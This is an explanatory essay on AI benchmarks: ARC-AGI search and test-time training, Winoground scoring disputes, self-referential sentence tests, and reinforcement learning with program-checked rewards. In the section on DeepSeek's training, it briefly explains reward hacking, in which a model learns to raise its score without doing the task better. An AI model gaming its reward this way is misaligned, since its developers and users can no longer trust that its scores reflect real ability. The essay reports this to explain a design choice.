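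A rule can fit the demonstrations and still be wrong for the new grid. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee built a search system that tried 3.1 billion programs on the 800 public tasks. It found programs that fitted the demonstrations for only 98 tasks, and it also got the new grid right for 88 of those. Since a program that fitted the demonstrations was right about nine times in ten, the main difficulty was finding one that fitted.

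By early 2024 the best contest score was still only 33%. But the 2020 entries, which relied on brute-force search, had together solved 49% of the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues see this as a flaw in the test, because solving a task by trying huge numbers of combinations doesn't require much intelligence. Chollet had warned in 2019 that a contest might expose shortcuts of this kind.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt combined program search with a language model. He had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task, ran them on the demonstrations, and had GPT-4o revise the most promising ones. This method scored 42% on the public evaluation tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones, compared with 9% and 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. The model was the same, so the gain came from the extra computation and the automatic check. Chollet and colleagues estimate that reaching 85% this way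 would take about 100 million programs per task and cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Other researchers tried to make more training data, which would allow the kind of practice Chollet had tried to make impossible. Michael Hodel wrote programs that produce endless new examples for each of the 400 training tasks, and another group released 400,000 synthetic tasks in the style of ARC, 400 times as many as in the original set.

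Fine-tuning on synthetic puzzles didn't help much by itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a score of about 10% for a leading language model fine-tuned on millions of synthetic examples, compared with under 5% for prompting alone. Each test puzzle had a new rule, so a large supply of similar puzzles was not enough.

The synthetic tasks became much more useful with test-time training, which Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman introduced to ARC in 2023. The model first trains on ARC-like tasks. When it receives a test task, it trains again on that task's demonstrations. Three examples are too few, so the developers add altered copies, such as rotated grids. The adjusted model then predicts the missing output, and the process starts again from the original model for the next task.

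Cole and Osman's team, MindsAI, raised its score on the private tasks from 33% in 2023 to 55.5% in the 2024 ARC Prize contest. The team kept its method secret, which made it ineligible for a prize. The ARChitects won with a score of 53.5%, using test-time training, and published their code. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize.

These weren't huge models. Contest entries had to solve all 100 tasks in under 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and the ARChitects' model had 8 billion parameters. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller network from 2025, with only 76,000 parameters, that scored between 20% and 34% by training on individual puzzles.

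Program search and direct prediction also solved different tasks. The best entries using either method alone scored about 40%, and the top systems of 2024 combined the two. These results relied on new training methods, custom-made data and extra computation at answering time, not on scale alone.

It is less clear whether these systems showed intelligence in Chollet's sense. Test-time training looks like learning a new skill from a few examples, but the successful teams also gave their models far more ARC-like practice than any person gets before trying the puzzles.

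Such practice has since become easier to produce, because a model can invent a task, solve it and train on the solution if a program confirms it is correct. The ARC Prize Foundation believes leading models have had training of this kind, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, but this doesn't show how many, or whether they explain its score. OpenAI's o3 first passed 75% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and the best models now score above 96%.

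## 2022 to early 2024: Winoground, self-referential sentences and the argument from scarce data

Winoground tests whether a model can match pictures with captions when both captions contain the same words. Each item has two photographs and two captions, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". People can tell at a glance which caption goes with which photograph. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) took Winoground's paired design from the Winograd schemas, but reordered the whole sentence instead of swapping one key word.

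Because both captions contain the same words, a model that doesn't use word order gives them the same rating for any picture and can't choose between them.

Four experts in language and computer vision wrote all 400 items. For each item, they had to think of a set of words that makes sense in two orders, then find a photograph for each meaning in the Getty Images library, such as one of a tree in a shopping cart and one of a shopping cart in a tree. The captions swap words that describe relations or qualities, such as verbs and prepositions, in 233 items, and swap objects in 141. The other 26 do both, sometimes by changing a word's part of speech, as in "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire". Thrush and colleagues list the time this work takes and the test's small size among its limitations.

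### Three scores, mostly below chance

A model rates how well each caption fits each picture, which gives four ratings per item. An item counts toward the text score if the right caption gets the higher rating for each picture, and toward the image score if the right picture gets the higher rating for each caption. A model that guesses at random meets either condition a quarter of the time, because it has to get two 50-50 comparisons right. The group score requires all four comparisons to be right, so the two correct pairings must have the two highest ratings. There are six ways to pick two ratings out of four, so a random guesser succeeds one time in six.

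For the human baseline, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one picture and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 combinations, and the rating was the share who said yes.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
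| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

Thrush and colleagues tested twelve kinds of model, and none beat chance on the image or group score. A score below chance usually means that a model makes the same choice twice. If it picks the same photograph for both captions, it gets one right and the other wrong, and gets no credit. RoBERTa failed Winograd pairs in the same way. The problem was worst on Winoground items whose two photographs came from a single series, with the same people in similar light. Most of the models had a group score of zero on these.

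Models trained on more pictures tended to do better. The correlation between the number of pictures and the group score was 0.75, but Thrush and colleagues excluded as outliers CLIP and FLAVA, which had far more training data than the rest. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, nearly a hundred times as many as UNITER, and still scored lower on all three measures. The trend therefore holds only among models with fairly little data.

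### What else made the items hard

Some of the items test more than word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) labelled the complications across the whole set. In 38 items the answer depends on something small, blurry or half hidden, such as the colour of a person's eyes. CLIP's image and group scores on these items were zero. Another 56 have an unusual picture, and 50 have an odd caption, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a photograph of a boat.

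Other items require outside knowledge. In one, the model has to read French labels and know which words mean hot and cold. In another, it has to know that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear warm-blooded. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) counts 78 of the 400 items (19.5%) as needing complex reasoning of this sort.

Some items are also ambiguous, because one caption fits both photographs or doesn't quite fit either. The answer is clear only to someone who compares both captions and both photographs, and the crowd workers never saw all four together. Their group score was lowest, at 41%, on items that depend on the most likely reading of a phrase. For example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, although the child is looking through the glass in one and only holding it in the other.

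The models also did badly on the remaining 171 items, which had none of these complications. The complications therefore don't account for the failure, though they did lower the scores.

Diwan and colleagues also tested three of the models on an easier task, finding each picture's caption among all 800. The right caption was in CLIP's top ten 78% of the time, compared with 16% for LXMERT, which was trained on only about 180,000 pictures. LXMERT often couldn't find the right subject, let alone the right word order. CLIP had learned to recognise what a picture was about from its much larger training set, but this barely showed in its Winoground score.

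Diwan and colleagues concluded that the models' main difficulty was probably in connecting the sentence with the picture, more than in processing the text. They made several rephrasings of each caption, for instance by replacing "cat" with "lion" or "viewing" with "looking at". Using the internal representations of UNITER or LXMERT, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the rephrasings of one caption from those of its twin for more than 80% of caption pairs, so these models did represent the two captions differently. But adding the rephrasings to the test raised the group scores by a point at most.

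### Did GPT-4.1 beat people?

Winoground scores rose sharply once developers added picture input to large language models. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, reached a group score of 58.75% with carefully tuned prompts. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) measured 69.75% for GPT-4.1. Changing the metric raised the same model's score to 91.38%, which they called the first result above the human estimate of 85.5%.

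Their metric, which they call group matching, assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one picture, so two captions and two pictures can be paired in only two ways. The model's choice is the pairing with the higher total rating. Suppose it rates the two correct matches 0.9 and 0.5 and the two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.3. The original group score gives no credit, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. Group matching gives credit, because the correct matches total 1.4 and the wrong ones 0.9. Random guessing succeeds half the time under group matching, compared with a sixth of the time under the original score.

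| | Original group score | Group matching |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| CLIP (B16) | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| SmolVLM (256 million parameters) | 7.3% | 61.8% |
| SigLIP (B16) | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| SigLIP (L16) | 13.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |
| Crowd workers | 85.5% | – |

The human figure comes from the original metric, so comparing it with 91.38% isn't fair. Any item that gets credit under the original metric also gets it under group matching, so people would score at least 85.5% on the new metric and probably more. On the magnifying-glass item, for example, the workers accepted the first caption for both photographs, a tie that gets no credit under the original metric. But they preferred the right photograph for the second caption, so the correct pairing has the higher total and would get credit under group matching.

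Zhu and colleagues argue that a model can achieve an original score as high as its new one. It picks a pairing by group matching, then trains on that pairing until its ratings satisfy the original rule. This procedure doesn't use the answers, but it trains the model on the test items. It also uses the fact that each caption matches a different picture, which the crowd workers could not do because they saw one combination at a time. The same procedure could raise a random guesser's original score from 17% to 50%.

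There is still a good case for group matching, because people would naturally pair off the captions if they saw both images and both captions at once. Thrush and colleagues expected human scores to be substantially higher under those conditions. A rough way to compare the two metrics is to measure how far each score lies between chance and 100%. GPT-4.1's 91.38% is 83% of the way up from a chance score of 50%, and the crowd workers' 85.5% is also 83% of the way up from a chance score of 16.7%, which would make them about equal.

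Zhu and colleagues also applied a training algorithm to the smaller models. It trains a model on its own most confident pairings, rescores all the pairings with the updated model, and gradually accepts less confident ones. This raised SigLIP (B16) from 67.0% to 72.5%. Both figures use group matching, so the gain doesn't come from a change of metric.

On the original metric, people still score higher than models in the most recent published results. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a group score of 75.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, 40 items short of the crowd workers' score. The researchers tested open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may well do better.

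The method of obtaining the ratings affects the score almost as much as the choice of model. Ramos and colleagues got their 75.5% by asking Qwen3.5-27B whether the picture matched the caption and using the probability of "yes" as the rating. When they used an older method, which splits the caption into several questions and accepts only definite answers, the same model scored 44.5%.

These gains don't show how much scale helped, because Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 differ from CLIP in design and training as well as being much larger. The newer design isn't enough on its own, since SmolVLM, a very small model of the same general kind, did no better than CLIP. *Long Story Short* (2025) found that Winoground was still hard for models of CLIP's type, including some with extra training on long captions. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 probably benefited from both their size and the other changes.

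### Sentences about themselves

In January 2024 Tristan Thrush and a largely new team published "I am a Strange Dataset", the collection that includes "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The title adapts Hofstadter's *I Am a Strange Loop*. The sentences are about themselves (self-referential) and about language (metalinguistic).

In every item, the wrong ending is true only of the unfinished sentence. For example, "The number of words in this sentence is" has eight words, which makes "eight" tempting, but the ending adds a word, so the right answer is "nine".

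The four writers found many other ways to meet these conditions. Some items require arithmetic, and others require knowledge of spelling, grammar, a foreign language or simple Python code. A few arrange their letters in the shape of another letter, and one describes how its emojis would taste. Of the 208 items, 200 form the test, three are examples in prompts and five make up the qualifying test for human workers.

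One writer also produced ten items that another of the experts couldn't understand without an explanation. Thrush and colleagues kept these separate and named them "I am an Impossible Dataset". One reads: "Now, I list a digit thirteens: pi. Letter count the words. Conceded? Errorless." The letter counts of its words are the first thirteen digits of pi (3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and so on). The false version ends in "Erroneous", which also has nine letters, so the digits are still right and the claim that they're wrong is false.

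### Generating and judging

The set's generation test checks which of the two endings the model assigns a higher probability after the shared beginning. In the validation test, the model labels a finished sentence true or false. It gets half a point for each of the two versions it labels correctly, so a model that always answers "true" scores 50%.

Some sentences are hard to judge true or false on their own. The answer key marks "Why doesn't this question have an answer? It does, though." as true, but GPT-4 called it false, and a reasonable person might too. Thrush and colleagues therefore added a relative version of the validation test, which a model passes if it is more likely to answer "true" for the true sentence than for its false counterpart. In this example, the counterpart ends "It just doesn't."

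They also asked models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict (chain of thought). A program then searched the text for "true" or "false". Many of the open models never gave a clear verdict, so their scores were as low as 0%.

Up to ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each sentence. They had to live in the United States, hold the site's "master" status and have at least 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of 95% or more. Their instructions were nearly the same as the prompt that gave models a few worked examples, so their scores are best compared with the models' scores on that prompt.

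| | Validation | Relative validation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | 60.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 55.3% | 57.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The human range of 89% to 93% therefore comes from two ways of scoring the same answers. GPT-4 scored between 59% and 66% across five versions of the validation test, and it was the only model significantly above chance on every version it took. It scored 66.0% when it wrote out its reasoning and 60.3% when it answered immediately, with both scored the same way. The gain is small, and the margins of error overlap.

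Thrush and colleagues considered generation the more important skill, but neither people nor GPT-4 has a score for it. GPT-4 could not be scored because OpenAI's interface revealed the probabilities of only the top five next words or word pieces, too few to compare whole endings. The best open model got 57% of the generation items right. The evidence that people beat models therefore covers only judging sentences, and nobody has tested whether people are also better at producing them.

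To test whether self-reference caused the difficulty, Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 of the items so that one sentence described another. One control, for example, begins "The number of words in the following sentence is nine" and then gives that sentence. Most models were still close to chance. GPT-4 did better on the controls than on the originals in all five comparisons, by 1 to 12 points, but only one of these differences was clearly larger than the margin of error. Self-reference may have made the sentences somewhat harder for GPT-4, but the models' main problem was that they couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence or identify a given word's position.

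### The argument from scarce data

Thrush and colleagues make their case about training data in one paragraph of an appendix. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Metalinguistic sentences take a very long time to write, even if they are easy to verify.
2. Training data therefore probably contain few of them.
3. People have almost surely seen even fewer.
4. People nevertheless do much better than models.
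5. So models "still have the wrong biases".

They add that Winoground is also slow to write and easy to check, and that it had remained unsaturated for well over a year.

A learner's bias is its tendency to draw one general rule from its examples when other rules would fit them equally well. If two learners see similar examples and the one that sees fewer does better, it probably has the more suitable bias. But clearer input or useful experience of another kind could also explain its better performance, and the argument works only if these make little difference.

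The second premise is less certain than it sounds. At the start of the same paper, Thrush and colleagues call metalinguistic self-reference "prevalent in many domains" and give "This paper has six sections" as an example. Both statements can be true if plain sentences of this type are common and tricky ones are rare. Even then, a model could learn something from the plain ones, just as single sentences with ambiguous pronouns could prepare it for Winograd schemas.

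The time it takes to write test items also can't explain the whole shortage of training data. The items are slow to write because each needs matched endings and a new idea, but training sentences need neither. A short program could print millions of correct statements like "The number of words in this sentence is nine", with varied wording and length. GPT-4 scored only 53% to 56% on the 62 items that involve arithmetic. At least some of the missing training data would have been easy to make, but apparently nobody had a reason to make it.

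The models tested on Winoground lacked training on contrasting captions. A caption like "there is a mug in some grass" is ordinary, and it tests word order only when paired with a caption that uses the same words in a different order. CLIP learned to match each picture with its own caption in a large batch, where most of the other captions described something else entirely. Recognising which words belonged with a picture was usually enough, so the training did little to teach CLIP what their order meant. Ramos and colleagues make a similar point about models trained for such coarse matching. This supports the conclusion that the models had the wrong biases, and it suggests that the training task was responsible. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. In 2022 Thrush and colleagues had themselves suggested training that emphasises similar but wrong pictures.

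Training on a small number of Winoground items didn't help either. Diwan and colleagues trained small classifiers on LXMERT's and UNITER's representations of 300 items and tested them on the remaining 100. None did appreciably better than chance. However, 300 is a tiny training set, and the two models themselves didn't change, so this is weak evidence about whether several thousand items would help a model that could learn from them.

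### What people bring to the test

The third premise compares only how many sentences of this type people and models have seen. People also prepare for them in other ways. At school they count words, spell them aloud, look for verbs and put jumbled sentences in order, and a teacher corrects their mistakes. They also see text as marks on a page. Models get something similar from the grammar books and spelling lists in their training text, but nobody has measured either kind of experience. People have almost certainly seen few sentences like "The penultimate word in this sentence is is", but it is much less certain that they have had less practice at the relevant skills than models.

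Models may also be at a disadvantage because they receive text in chunks, called tokens, and so can't directly see how many letters a word has or how the lines are arranged. A person would have similar difficulty counting the letters in words read aloud. Thrush and colleagues mention this possibility but call their discussion speculative, since they didn't test it.

Their results by type of item suggest that the trouble went beyond letters. If tokens were the main obstacle, items about letters and other parts of words should have been the hardest. Averaged over all the models, the score on those items was 51.5%, compared with 47.7% on items about where a word stands in a sentence and 48.6% on items about imagined changes to a sentence. The models did slightly better, at 55.7%, on the group that includes taste, sound and visual layout. These scores are too close to chance to rank the obstacles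 reliably.

Ambiguous items explain little of people's lead over GPT-4. The relative validation test largely removes their effect, but the lead shrinks only from 29 points to 27.

Leaving out the ten "impossible" items favoured people, because an expert had failed on them, but the effect is small. If people had got all ten wrong, their two scores would have dropped to about 85% and 89%.

A more serious problem is that researchers publish challenge sets when current models fail them. If models pass a set that was written slowly and carefully, researchers have much less reason to publish it, and nobody cites it as evidence about scarce data. Two hard-to-write tests that models failed therefore can't show that such tests are hard for models in general. Showing that would require comparing them with slow-to-write tasks that models do well on and quick-to-write tasks that they fail.

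How hard a test item is to write and how hard it is for models sometimes go together, but neither reliably predicts the other. Winograd schemas were hard to write, yet GPT-3 answered 88% of them correctly without fine-tuning. GPT-4 was close to chance on items like statements about the number of words in a sentence, which are easy for a program to write.

A weaker form of the argument still has some force. The best model of January 2024 had been trained on far more text than any person reads, including a great deal about words and grammar, yet it couldn't judge these sentences nearly as well as people could. It had learned less from its experience, which is the kind of inefficiency that Chollet's definition of intelligence describes. The appendix can't show whether the cause was the models' design, their training task or the form of their input.

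### Four sizes of model

Thrush and colleagues ended their paragraph by asking whether the biases would "change simply with model scale". They had a little evidence from averaging the scores of their open models at four sizes, using every measure except chain of thought. They didn't print the averages, but their full results give about 52.9% for models with 7 billion parameters, 53.3% for 13 billion, 54.7% for two versions of the Mixtral model and 55.3% for 70 billion.

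The four averages rise with each increase in size. If size made no difference, all 24 possible orders would be equally likely, and only one rises throughout. The probability of getting that order by chance is therefore 1/24, or *p* = 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

This is the lowest value that four points can produce with such a test, and it depends on counting only a steady rise. If a steady fall had counted too, *p* would have been 1/12, or 0.083. The result also depends on leaving out the chain-of-thought scores, which don't rise steadily with size. Leaving them out was sensible, because so many models had failed to give a verdict.

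The models at the four sizes also differ in other ways. They come from several developers, and Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its place in the order is debatable. The Llama 2 models make a cleaner comparison because Meta trained all three sizes. The plain versions improved steadily with size, averaging 52.0%, 54.3% and 56.6%. The chat versions, which were trained further for conversation, averaged 52.6%, 52.3% and 54.1%.

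So larger models probably did a bit better. But *p* measures only how surprising the order is, and the improvement was only 2.4 points for ten times as many parameters. At that pace, it would take about fifteen more tenfold increases to reach the crowd workers' average of 91%, and no one could build a model that large. Scores needn't rise in a straight line, though, and scores this close to chance are a poor guide to how much larger models would do. GPT-4 averaged 62.5% on the four comparable measures it was tested on, well above the open models. It can't be added to the trend as a fifth point, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size and its training differed too.

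In the paper's conclusion, Thrush and colleagues say that scale beyond 70 billion parameters "may be needed" for models to match people. In the appendix they doubt that scale will be enough. Both can be true, since scale could be necessary without being sufficient. But there is little evidence that it is necessary, only that no model up to that size had succeeded by January 2024 with the training methods of the time. Smaller models later did well on other tests by different means. Qwen3.5-27B reached 75.5% on Winoground, and the model that won the 2024 ARC Prize had 8 billion parameters.

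Nobody seems to have published a newer model's score on the self-referential sentences. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (February 2026) still cites the near-chance results from two years earlier. Today's models can reason at length and run code, so they would almost certainly do much better than GPT-4 did. But a high score obtained that way wouldn't show whether scale alone closes the gap. Testing that would require models of several sizes with the same training, answering immediately and without tools.

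## Late 2024 to 2026: training models on answers that a program can check

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that o3, a new reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the grid puzzles that Chollet had designed to be impossible to practise for. GPT-4o had scored 5% on those tasks earlier that year. o3 reached 87.5% with much more computation.

| Setting | Attempts per task | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks | Cost per semi-private task |
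|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less computation | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | about $27 |
| More computation | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 |

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. This raised the score on the semi-private tasks by 12 points, at about 170 times the price. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

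The costs in the table are estimates, because o3 had no price yet. ARC Prize first estimated $6,677 for all 400 public tasks in the cheaper setting, or about $60 per million tokens. The table uses the later price of a related model, o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens.

OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, or 300 puzzles. This was allowed, since those tasks are meant for training and the test tasks have different rules. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version of o3 without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. It probably doesn't explain most of the score, because an earlier language model fine-tuned on millions of synthetic ARC examples had reached only about 10%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

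Chollet wrote in the announcement that scaling up the models of 2019 to 2023 would not have produced this result, and that "architecture is everything". OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked, but he guessed that it searched through many possible lines of reasoning and had learned to do so from examples written or labelled by human experts. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a reasoning model without a new architecture or human examples of reasoning.

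### Learning from accepted answers

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two papers from 2024. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with pretraining only, and repeated four steps:

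1. The model receives a question in a field such as mathematics, programming or logic. It makes 16 separate attempts, each time writing out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A program checks the answers. In mathematics it compares them with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with a further reward for using the required format.
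3. The program calculates how far each reward is above or below the average for the group.
4. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more probable and the text of below-average attempts less probable. Limits on the size of each change stop the model from drifting too far at once.

The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, is named after step 3. An attempt with reward *r* has an advantage of (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

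Suppose the model makes eight attempts and the checker accepts two. Ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If the checker had accepted only one attempt, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a success counts for more when successes are rarer.

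The checker tests only the final answer. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every step of an accepted attempt therefore gets the same credit, including any wrong turns. This matters less over many attempts, because useful steps appear in accepted attempts more often than useless ones do.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, with about 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer without any instruction to write more, so the higher score reflects more test-time computation as well as better training.

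Guo and colleagues checked answers with fixed rules because scores from a second model are more prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without doing the task any better. Tasks such as creative writing have no reliable rules for checking answers. When the team trained the final R1 on general requests, they used scores from other models only in the last 400 rounds, because longer training with those scores might have led to reward hacking.

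### How a test can hold out for years and then fall

If the checker rejects all eight attempts, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The same happens if the checker accepts all eight, but then the model has little left to learn from it.

A model with a success rate of *p* gets at least one of *k* attempts right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table shows how quickly this rises.

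| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |

On a 200-item test, a model with a success rate of 0.1% would probably get nothing right and one with a rate of 1% would get about two items right, so both would seem unable to do the task. In training on similar questions, though, the better model's groups of attempts would contain a success to learn from almost ten times as often. As it improved, more groups would contain a success, and it would learn faster. Models could therefore fail a test for years and then solve it within months, once they became good enough to succeed occasionally.

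That is an inference from the arithmetic, and it assumes that the model has some chance on every question. A model that always solves one question in a hundred and never solves the others would also average 1%, and further training of this kind would achieve nothing. The history of ARC-AGI-1 fits the pattern, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about o3's training to show that this was the cause.

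If the inference is right, larger models matter even when their scores barely change, because scale could raise the success rate from 0.1% to 1%. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes the related point that GPT-2 seems unlikely to acquire advanced reasoning from this training, however long it continues.

Items with two options almost never have this problem. On a Winograd schema, a model guessing at random would get at least one of eight attempts right 99.6% of the time. But many of those right answers would be luck, so the model would learn much less from each one than from a correct ARC grid or a working program.

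### Wei's law and its critics

In July 2025 Jason Wei proposed what he called the "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
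- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can be checked at the same time.
- The verdict closely matches the real quality of the answer.
- The checker can rank answers by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar claim in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces. He argued that a model can practise a task if it can start again after a failure, make many attempts and receive a reward for success.

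Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the record of popular benchmarks can't show that AI solved them because they were easy to check.

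Most benchmarks don't meet the fifth condition, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei replies that averaging the results over many examples gives a continuous score. That works for a model that sometimes succeeds, but if the model always fails, the average is zero however many examples there are. For example, anyone can check a guess at a long password immediately, but a failed guess gives no hint about whether it was close.

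None of the five conditions is about the supply of questions. Wei's best example of his law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeated guessing and checking. One of its problems is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A single question is enough because the only aim is to answer it, and any smaller outer hexagon counts as progress. But a model meant to judge sentences that refer to themselves needs practice on many other sentences first.

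Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can invent in a minute but which would take years to test. In mathematics, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm how it was made, which is very hard for large numbers. It is also easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop.

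The usual reply is that whoever produces an answer can be asked for the evidence too. A checker given the two primes only has to confirm that they are prime and multiply them. Asking for evidence also helps with handmade test items such as Thrush and colleagues' ten "impossible" sentences, which another expert could presumably check once the writer had explained them.

An explanation is less useful for showing that nothing is wrong. A reported bug in a program is usually easy to confirm, but confirming that the program has no bugs is much harder. Similarly, anyone can see a second correct answer to a puzzle once someone points it out, but the puzzle's writer can't easily prove that none exists.

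Alperen Keles, whose earlier writing on verification Wei recommends, also objects that a computer checks only the facts somebody chose to test, and that two people would not write the same tests for the same system. Wei says that any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, which may be true of posting a photograph but not of storing passwords safely.

People may also call a task "unverifiable" partly because current models are so bad at it. Suppose a tester writes twenty automatic checks for a website, and every model produces code that doesn't run. All the scores are zero, so the checks seem useless for training. If later models pass eight or fifteen checks, the same checks can separate better attempts from worse ones.

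### Making puzzles cheaply

Someone still has to supply the questions for this kind of training. R1-Zero's figures imply about 208,000 different questions, since it went through its collection 1.6 times. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $30 per question, writing that many by hand would cost $6.2 million. Mathematics and programming contests had already produced many suitable questions, but no similar collection of self-referential sentences exists.

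Much smaller collections can also work, because the model tries each question many times. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. Its success rate on a single attempt at these training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but part of that gain may not carry over to new problems.

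Programs can also generate logic puzzles other than Sudoku. SATBench, an example given by Waugh (2026) in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, turns logical formulas into puzzles. Waugh's own collection has 62,231 grid puzzles of 94 kinds, which 814 people wrote and shared through a Japanese puzzle site. Much of the checking was automatic. A solving program confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution, which is the hardest part for people to check by eye.

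A second program checks the board after every move and reports which rule the move broke, such as the rule that shaded cells can't touch. This could help when a group contains no successes, because a model could earn partial rewards for good moves in puzzles it never finishes. Waugh built the tools for this kind of training but didn't train a model with them.

The checks also help models while they answer. With no change in size, GPT-5.2 went from solving 0.3% of a 300-puzzle test without reasoning to 27.0% at its highest reasoning setting. On a smaller set, the same model went from 20.2% to 56.0% when it could check the board as it worked.

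Language puzzles are harder to produce automatically. In school linguistics contests, the solver typically sees sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, works out the grammar and translates new sentences. The puzzle must contain everything needed to solve it, and no plausible wrong answer should fit the examples equally well.

Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, had GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 write 18 puzzles about Greek, Gujarati and Spanish. The prompts contained rules for good puzzles and up to four examples. The results were mixed:

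| Result | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Valid | 6 |
| Needed outside knowledge of the language | 7 |
| Asked for translations already printed in the puzzle | 4 |
| Contained incorrect Gujarati | 1 |

The valid puzzles were mostly easy and below contest level. Three of the best young contestants in the United States also tried a sample, with up to 15 minutes for each puzzle. They solved two shortened contest puzzles and a generated Spanish one, though all three already knew some Spanish. They got only one answer right between them on a generated Greek puzzle, because the puzzle required knowledge of Greek that it didn't provide.

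If one puzzle in three is valid and an expert spends the full 15 minutes on each candidate, each valid puzzle takes an average of 45 minutes of expert time to find. That yield might be good enough if the invalid ones could be thrown out quickly. An answer key makes solutions to these puzzles easy to grade, but checking whether a puzzle is sound means trying to solve it.

The same o1 outscored the average contestant on most types of existing puzzle, so being able to solve puzzles didn't mean it could write them. Some of its success probably came from already knowing the languages. In one puzzle the solver had to read place names in the Georgian alphabet, and o1 gave "Georgia" where the letters spell "Sakartvelo", the country's name in Georgian.

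Models newer than GPT-4o and o1 may write better puzzles. However, *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still described writing contest-level puzzles as beyond the most advanced models. It instead used a mechanical procedure that takes a puzzle with known translations, fills in the missing answers and shuffles one side, so that the solver has to match each sentence to its translation.

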